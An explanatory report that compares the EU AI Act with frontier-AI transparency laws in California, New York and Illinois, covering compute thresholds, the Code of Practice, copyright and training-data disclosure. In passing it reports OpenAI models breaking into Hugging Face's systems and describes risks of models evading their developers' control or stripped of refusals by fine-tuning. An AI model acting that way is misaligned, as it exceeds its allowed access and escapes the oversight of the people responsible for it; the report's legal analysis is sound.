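# The EU AI Act and the availability of frontier AI models, compared with US state transparency laws

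## The AI Act and the three state laws in outline

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates products that use AI and, in a separate chapter, the companies that develop the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The United States has no federal statute of this kind, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of the most powerful models, often called frontier models. Largely the same companies, most of them American, have to follow all four laws. For people in Europe, the practical question is whether EU law can keep a frontier model from them, and whether the state laws do anything similar to users in the United States.

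None of these laws requires a developer to obtain a licence or official approval before releasing a model. After release, the AI Act's *Article 93, Power to request measures* (2024), allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to ask a company to restrict a model's supply in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and a company that refuses risks a fine. No authority in the three states has a comparable power to take a model off the market. Illinois comes closest to a permit system. According to a comparison of the four laws by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, a large developer must from 2027 file a disclosure statement with Illinois before it can run a frontier model there, and the state can fine it $1,000 for each day it operates without one. The developer must also pay a fee and renew the statement each year, but the statement covers who owns the company,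 and no official has to assess the model first.

### The terms

The Act's chapter on models covers "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These include the large language models behind chatbots. Models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping fall outside the definition until they reach the market. The Act also distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is what people use. ChatGPT is a system, the GPT model that generates its answers is a general-purpose model, and OpenAI has duties for each.

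The duties fall on the "provider". In the wording reprinted by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. The European Commission applies the rules to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under *Article 3* of the Act, "placing on the market" means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

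Under this definition, a company that never offers a particular model in the EU generally does not take on the Act's duties for that model, so it can lawfully avoid them by withholding the model. The state laws are harder to avoid this way. California's applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a large enough model, whether or not they sell it there.

All four laws measure a model's size by the total computation used to train it, counted in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The Act's stricter tier of "models with systemic risk" starts above 10^25 FLOPs, and the states' "frontier model" category starts above 10^26. The abbreviation is easy to misread as operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an otherwise careful comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think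 tank, makes this mistake.

"Not available in Europe" can describe different situations. A model may arrive weeks after its American launch, or on time but without some of its features. A developer may offer it only to organisations it has vetted, a practice known as trusted access. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, restricted the release of its Mythos model in this way in April 2026. Europeans may also get no access, possibly for reasons that originate outside Europe. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

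### Rules for systems, rules for models

Most of the AI Act works like European product-safety law. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of pictures to build facial recognition databases. The second covers high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Providers may sell systems for these uses only if the systems meet detailed requirements, and in some cases only after an outside body has checked them. The third level covers chatbots and image generators, which carry lighter duties, mainly to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine or that a machine made the picture. Systems at the lowest level carry almost no duties.

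General-purpose models fit poorly into this scheme because their risk depends on how people later use them. According to CSIS, the EU scrambled to adapt its draft to generative models in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. The Act now covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, Articles 51 to 56. Articles 51 and 52 divide them into an ordinary tier and a stricter one for models with systemic risk. Article 53 sets out the duties of every provider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises these as keeping certain documentation and sharing it with authorities or with companies that build on the model, adopting a copyright policy, and publishing a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 requires providers of models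 with systemic risk to also assess and reduce dangers of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. Article 56 deals with codes of practice.

Some high-risk systems must pass an outside check before sale, but the chapter has no similar requirement. The provider of even the largest model decides when to launch it and is accountable for that decision afterwards.

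### When the Act applies, and what the EU postponed

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission dates the first bans to 2 February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models to 2 August 2025, and the last provisions to 2 August 2028 at the latest. No one could enforce the model duties for their first year, because the Commission gained the power to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). This extra time matters little here, because developers replace their leading models so often that few people would still call one from before August 2025 a frontier model.

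The AI Office does this work within the Commission. It sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggests. In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports these questions alongside an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers ask the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The letter fairly reflects the state of enforcement, since the Commission had its full set of powers but had so far used only the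 mildest.

The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widely known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the remaining rules were due to apply. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. The EU justified the delay by citing late technical standards and national authorities that member states had not yet set up. Providers of generative systems already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output as artificial in a machine-readable way. From the same date, the Act also bans "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

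The regulation did not delay the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It rewrote two of the points in Article 113 that set the Act's start dates and added another, but left the point covering the model chapter unchanged. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), both client notes from law firms, read the regulation the same way.

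The regulation also clarified who supervises what. The Commission has sole authority over models. The AI Office now also has sole authority over systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as border control and the courts. In practice, a large developer's chatbot and the model inside it are mostly supervised by a single office in Brussels rather than 27 national regulators.

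### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for models in a few broad articles. Most of the detail that people mean by "EU law" when they compare it with the American statutes is in a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the Code in a process open to companies and other interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers. A third chapter, on safety and security, is longer and more demanding, and is for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. The written safety framework and the confidential report on each model, for example, come from this chapter.

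Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's duties. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, though that certainty is limited. In the 2026 amendment, the EU dropped the option of approving such codes by a formal legal act, on the ground that they have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. This means a regulator does not have to assume that a company complies with the Act because it follows the Code. Signatories do get a method of showing compliance that the Commission has publicly judged adequate.

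Some 26 companies were among the first to sign on 1 August 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The current list is shorter. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, names 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI appears separately, because it signed only the chapter on safety and security; for transparency and copyright it must find its own way of proving compliance. Meta declined to sign and is still missing from the list. So are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. (A second code, on labelling AI-generated content, has a confusingly similar name and, by the European Commission's count, more than 180 signatories. It does not deal with model safety.)

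Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code, and it has become the ordinary route to compliance. Meta has not signed, which does not bar its models from Europe, but the company and the AI Office have to argue about what counts as "adequate means" of compliance without an agreed text.

### From a veto to three state laws

The state laws followed a failed California bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. According to CSIS, it placed obligations on model developers, companies that supply computing power and auditors, and its "kill switch" provision would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but industry fought it hard and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included a kill switch.

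When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, which came out in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's narrower follow-up bill, SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

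New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the signed version closely follows SB 53. The state amended it again in March 2026. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois law uses the definitions and thresholds shared by the California and New York laws and adds a yearly audit by an outside firm.

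CSIS concludes from this sequence that the heaviest proposals failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. That description seems right, and it explains much of the difference between the state laws and the EU AI Act. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three statutes a de facto national standard, on the reasoning that developers will offer their models in those states along with the rest of the country. Whether the standard lasts depends partly on the federal government, since the Trump administration wants federal law to override state laws.

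The four laws start as follows.

| Law | Became law | First duties for model developers | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | August 2026: enforcement begins; August 2027: enforcement extends to models on the market before August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | None |
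| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028: safety frameworks and yearly audits |

In early December 2026, only the AI Act and California's law bind developers. Two other bills that follow the same pattern, Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630, were still at earlier stages when CSIS surveyed them in June 2026.

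## Which models and companies each law reaches

The AI Act classifies models by their capabilities, estimated mainly from the computation used in training, and applies to companies of any size. The state laws combine a computation threshold with a test of the company's revenue. The EU's threshold for its stricter tier is a tenth of the states' threshold, and the Commission can also decide to place models below it in that tier, so the Act covers considerably more models.

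### The two EU thresholds

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model relies on the phrase "significant generality", which a developer can't measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. That is roughly the computation developers use to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the Act's preamble treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality.

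The rule has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't meet the definition even at 10^24 FLOPs, because it performs one narrow task, while a smaller model meets it if it handles a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The stricter tier has a different legal test, based on capability. Under the European Commission's current edition of *Article 51*, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs. The Commission expects the required level of capability to rise as the best models improve.

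The threshold is still 10^25, even after the July 2026 amendments to the Act. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He wrote that the threshold reflected 2023 technology and expected tens of models to exceed it within months.

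### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for the stricter tier, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's edition of *Article 52*. This can be long before launch. Companies reserve computing power well ahead of a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

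With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It must prove this, for example with benchmark results or forecasts showing that the model will fall well short of the leading ones. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because in its view the model still poses the risks and the safeguards are only a way to manage them. Filing an argument does not suspend any duties. If the Commission agrees, the stricter duties end when it informs the provider, and the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

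This route is of little use to the developer of a leading model. It could help a company whose model is large but unremarkable, and there will be more such models as training gets cheaper while the threshold stays the same.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOPs as carrying systemic risk if it judges, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model matches the leading ones in capability or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. After six months, the model's provider can ask for a reassessment, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

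Designation does not seem to be an early priority. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal Commission document listed further rules on the designation criteria among the work to set aside in 2026. The Commission can still designate models using the criteria already in the annex, but developers of small, capable models have little guidance on when it would.

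### The state test

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data), reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power.

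The law classes a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, but smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes both tiers, while CSIS wrongly describes the law as covering only large developers.

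New York and Illinois use the same two numbers. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York also exempts accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research.

The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold, so a start-up with one very large model and almost no income would have all the EU duties for models with systemic risk, but only the lighter of the duties in the state laws.

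The states' computation threshold is also a fixed rule. A developer above it cannot avoid the law by arguing that its model is unremarkable, and no California official can extend the law to a dangerous model below it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose a way to deal with smaller developers if they came to pose substantial catastrophic risk, according to CSIS, but the legislature dropped that provision. Instead, California's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions, which the legislature would have to enact. New York's regulator can make rules directly, Gluck notes. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

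### A worked example

Developers can estimate training computation with a simple formula, which the Commission includes in its guidelines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the computation in FLOPs, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. The Commission gives the formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for them the formula is usually adapted to count only these "active" parameters.

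The table applies the formula to one of the Commission's own small examples and to two invented models of roughly frontier size.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Computation | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | Ordinary tier | Outside |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Stricter tier | Outside |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Stricter tier | Frontier model |

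The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model has to assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU but has no duties for this model under California's SB 53. Further training could bring the model under SB 53, but the developer would have to add more than 6.4 × 10^25 FLOPs of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, nearly twice the compute used in the original run.

The trillion-parameter model's training compute is only 20% above the state threshold, which is less than the 30% error the Commission allows in an estimate. Two engineers could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the model exceeds the threshold. SB 53's definition of a frontier model does not specify a method of estimation or a margin of error.

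A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Using the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, with half of that achieved in practice), 10,000 chips would take a little over three weeks to reach 10^25 FLOPs. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would require 100,000 chips.

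The number of models above each threshold is uncertain because outsiders often have to estimate the computation used. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, was tracking around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs and three above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concludes that the state laws would in practice cover only those two companies. Two is probably too low, since Epoch's count leaves out models for which it has no good estimate. METR also lists Google and Anthropic among the companies the state laws govern. On Epoch's figures, the EU's stricter tier held about six times as many models as the states' frontier category.

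### What the thresholds miss

Training computation is a fair guide to capability when developers all train in roughly the same way. It is less reliable when a developer uses distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", because the student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. The Commission's counting rules exclude the computation used to train the teacher. They include the computation used to generate the student's training text, unless that text is publicly accessible, but this amount is often small by comparison.

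Suppose the trillion-parameter model in the table generates 1 trillion tokens of training text for a 30-billion-parameter student model, which trains on 5 trillion tokens in all. Training the student takes 9 × 10^23 FLOPs, and generating the text takes about 2 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. The total is 2.9 × 10^24 FLOPs, less than a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and even further below the states' threshold, although training the teacher took forty times as much.

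An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models with computing costs of at least $5 million. CSIS connects this tier to the alarm over R1, the cheap and capable model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The final law has no such tier. CSIS thinks legislators probably realized that a rule naming one technique would miss small, powerful models made in other ways, which seems a good reason to have dropped the tier.

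The totals also exclude computation used after training. The Act's preamble limits the count to activities "prior to deployment", and the state definition covers only training. Many current models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more computing power. A company can therefore make a released model considerably more capable by letting it reason for longer or running many copies of it, without adding to the legal total.

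The EU can close both gaps by designating models, because designation depends on capability and impact. The states would need new legislation to close them, though in New York new rules might be enough. Neither gap matters much for the largest models, which exceed every threshold. The thresholds are likely to miss models that follow a year or so later, when other developers reach similar capability with far less training.

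### Reach across borders

Whether the AI Act covers a model depends on where a company supplies it, regardless of the channel. The Commission's examples of channels include downloads, cloud services, chatbots, phone apps and APIs (connections that let other companies' software use a model).

The AI Act can also reach developers that supply the European market only indirectly. Suppose an American developer provides a model to another American company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe. By default, the Commission treats the developer as the model's provider, even though it has no European customers of its own. The developer can prevent this by excluding use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The company that sells the product in Europe then becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Most product companies would struggle to meet those duties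 for a model they didn't train, so such an exclusion would probably keep the model out of other companies' European products as well.

The definitions in California's SB 53 contain no geographical limit. Gluck contrasts this with New York's law, which applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Illinois requires a disclosure statement for developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, according to Greenberg Traurig. These differences have little effect on a company that sells a model throughout the United States, but a developer that kept a model entirely out of New York and Illinois could escape much of those two laws, though not California's.

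### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run the model. The Act exempts these developers from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because the weights reveal little about either.

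To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a model needs a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute it freely. A licence limited to research does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The provider also cannot charge for the model, and the Commission counts a provider as charging if it offers the model only on its own site alongside paid advertising. Many models that their developers call "open" would fail one of these tests.

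The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk, so a provider that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties as one that keeps them secret. California's basic definitions do not distinguish between open and closed models either. To "deploy" a model under California's law includes making it available to others for copying or modification, so publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deployment.

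### Modified and older models

Companies often adapt one another's models, and the Commission wanted to avoid making each of them a provider. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a third of the computation used to train the original model. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the table, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is more than it takes to train a model with systemic risk from scratch. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, it applies a third of the relevant EU threshold instead.

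The Commission says that few modifications currently meet this criterion. When a modification to an ordinary model does, the new provider only has to document its own changes and data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified version does too, and its provider has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

A threshold of one-third of the original computation can miss dangerous changes that need far less. Someone with the weights of an open model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of that computation. The Commission could still call this a significant change in systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative. However, the Commission assures developers in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will not make them providers. The state laws seem even less likely to cover this case. California defines a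 frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use, so a light modification of another company's model seems to fall outside its law.

The Commission considers a model to begin with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. It treats everything the original developer later builds from that run, including modified versions, as the same model.

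This affects the grace period, which gives models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies it to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A developer could therefore argue that a version launched in 2026 has until August 2027 if it comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on the market before the 2025 date. This would not help a developer that has since trained a new base model. The Commission also does not require providers of these older models to retrain them, or make them unlearn data, where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but providers must disclose and justify such cases.

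### Models used only inside the developer

Leading developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and some models never go on sale. On a first reading, the Act does not seem to cover these models, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research or prototyping. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a second exclusion, in Article 2(8).

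The Commission's guidelines make this less certain. They list purely internal use as an example of placing a model on the market if the company depends on the model to deliver what it sells to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own model and used it to decide on loans would clearly be covered. It is harder to say whether this covers an AI company whose unreleased model writes the code for its commercial products or helps to train its next model.

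Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume in-house models are out of scope. She wrote after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. She is also concerned about AI that develops its own successors, because much of that work would happen inside a company before any release.

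The case for covering such models is strongest where the company could not offer its product without them. The case against is that building the next model is research and development in the ordinary sense, and that the Act treats a model as placed on the market only if the company supplies it. A company that uses its own model in California does not supply it to anyone. The Commission's example relies on a loose reading of that wording, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the reading is too loose. Until then, the Act probably covers a model that runs part of a service sold in Europe, but probably not one used purely for internal research.

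If a developer plans to release a model in Europe, however, the Commission expects it to assess the model's systemic risks continuously from the start of the main training run. That period would include any months of internal use before launch.

California's SB 53 directly covers a large developer's internal use of its own models. The developer's published safety framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. METR lists the same reporting duty for New York and Illinois.

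California's requirement to summarize "any assessment" is modest, since the developer decides how thorough the assessment is. But it applies even if the developer doesn't plan to sell the model, which is one of the few cases state law covers that the AI Act does not clearly cover.

### The harms in scope

The Act and the state laws also differ in which dangers a developer has to consider. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no minimum number of victims.

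The Code of Practice narrows this to four risks that every signatory has to assess for a model in the stricter tier. METR lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The states use the term "catastrophic risk" and attach numbers to it. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of the following:

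- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The state list does not include harmful manipulation. If a model could shift an election by persuading millions of voters, a signatory of the Code would have to treat that as a possible systemic risk. That would not count under California's law, because it involves no injury or property damage.

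The difference over cyberattacks is less obvious but may matter more in practice. The state definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It would seem to exclude an attack in which a criminal directs a model step by step to shut down a hospital network, however much the model helped. The Code's category of cyber offence does not require the model to act alone. The words "single incident" in the state definition also exclude harm that builds up gradually, such as thousands of small frauds that together cost more than $1 billion.

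California also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Gluck notes that a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Unlike the Code's four headings, the state list names theft, extortion and violence by a model acting on its own. A signatory of the Code would have to consider these as forms of cyber offence or loss of control.

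## Disclosure of training data, copyright policy and technical documentation

Articles 53 and 54 of the AI Act set duties on documentation, copyright, training data and appointing an EU representative. These duties apply regardless of a model's risk, so they could delay the release of a small image generator as easily as a leading chatbot. Some also concern decisions that a developer made long before launch. Although a company can write missing documentation in a few weeks, it can't easily remove a book from a model already trained on it.

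### Documentation and the EU representative

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must keep its technical documentation up to date and supply it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The documentation covers training, testing and evaluation results. Annex XI of the Act adds details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, the origin of the training data, the computing power used and the known or estimated energy consumption. The authorities must keep all of this confidential.

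Providers must give a separate set of information to companies that build the model into their own products. It must be enough for these companies to understand the model's capabilities and limits well and to meet their own duties under the Act, though the provider can still protect its trade secrets. The Code of Practice combines both sets in one form that marks which items are for each audience. Signatories agree to keep every version of the form for ten years after the model's launch, and normally to answer these companies' further questions within 14 days. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for these companies.

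Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in writing before the model reaches the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its other duties, keeps a copy for the authorities and answers their questions. A representative who believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

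None of this should delay a large developer, which already has most of the information and can easily afford a representative. A small foreign company might decide that Europe isn't worth the trouble, unless it publishes its model's weights and qualifies for the open-source exemption from all three duties.

### The copyright policy

EU copyright law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for patterns and other information. Rightholders can opt out. Online, they usually do so in a machine-readable form such as robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should not visit. After an opt-out, a developer needs the rightholder's permission to mine the work.

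Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining with state-of-the-art technology. Providers don't have to publish the policy, although the Code encourages signatories to publish a summary. Under the Code's copyright chapter, signatories that crawl the web must not bypass paywalls or visit known piracy sites, and must follow robots.txt and other widely used opt-out signals. They also agree to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to appoint a contact for complaints.

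In August 2026, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It wrote to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

### Does the policy have to cover training outside the EU?

American companies develop most frontier models and can copy works and train on them in the United States. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) says the copyright duty applies to any model a company places on the EU market, wherever it was trained. This reading comes from the Act's preamble. Article 53 itself doesn't mention training abroad, and although a court can use a preamble to interpret a law, a preamble can't create a duty on its own.

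The argument against the broad reading of Article 53, under which it covers training outside the EU, is that copyright is territorial. Each country's law governs copying on its own territory, so American law determines whether a company may copy a French novel onto a server in Virginia. Article 53 requires a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright". If that law does not apply to copying in Virginia, the company has nothing to comply with there, and the Commission would be applying European copyright law outside the EU if it demanded compliance.

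Supporters of the broad reading see the copyright policy as a condition for selling in Europe, separate from whether anyone infringed copyright abroad. The EU already sets similar conditions for other imports, such as its ban on illegally caught fish, which applies even to fish caught far from European waters. According to the preamble, the rule is also meant to stop developers from gaining a competitive advantage in the EU by training where copyright standards are lower.

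The narrow reading fits copyright law better, but it would require almost nothing of the companies behind most frontier models, which legislators plainly did not intend. Even on the broad reading, the Commission enforces the duty, and the Act does not obviously give authors a new right to sue over training abroad.

The EU's Court of Justice has its first case on generative AI, but it may not settle whether EU copyright can protect works against training outside the EU. Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, sued Google over answers in which the Gemini chatbot drew on its articles. Szpunar (2026) discusses the question in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, his non-binding advice to the Court. But he considers the training questions hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and he recommends that the Court not answer them. He also warns that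 some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional.

Szpunar sees less territorial difficulty when a chatbot retrieves articles to answer a query, and he thinks EU law can regulate this use in the Hungarian case. A company that trains entirely in the United States may therefore still have to deal with European press publishers' rights once its chatbot operates in Europe.

For companies that signed the Code's copyright chapter, the dispute matters little in practice, because their commitments under the chapter aren't limited to crawling inside the EU. It matters more to Meta and xAI, which didn't sign that chapter. If the broad reading is right, a developer that ignored European opt-outs when training a model in America could retrain the model, keep it out of the EU, or release it there and argue with the Commission. This is the clearest way Article 53 could leave Europeans without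 access to a model.

### The public summary of training content

The training summary is the only one of these documents that the Act requires providers to publish. According to the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), they must complete it before placing the model on the EU market. They should post it on their website and wherever they distribute the model to the public, as Slaughter and May's *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content* explains.

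The template is a six-page form with three parts. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes it in detail. The first part identifies the provider and the model and gives the types and overall size of the data. The second covers the data's sources: public datasets, private datasets, material from the provider's own crawlers, user data, synthetic data (text or images made by other AI models) and any other sources. The provider uses the third part to explain how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

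Some of the answers are coarse. Providers report the amount of training text only by choosing one of three bands, which are divided at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, both fall in the top band. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers must name large public datasets and list the most heavily crawled internet domains, in principle the top 10% by volume of content. Maynard therefore overstates the template's limits when he writes that it requires no dataset names. A newspaper could learn from the domain list that a developer had crawled its site, but not which articles the developer used.

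Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the duty to publish them began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only brief descriptions of the training data in the documents published with each model. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five completed summaries, none from a major provider.

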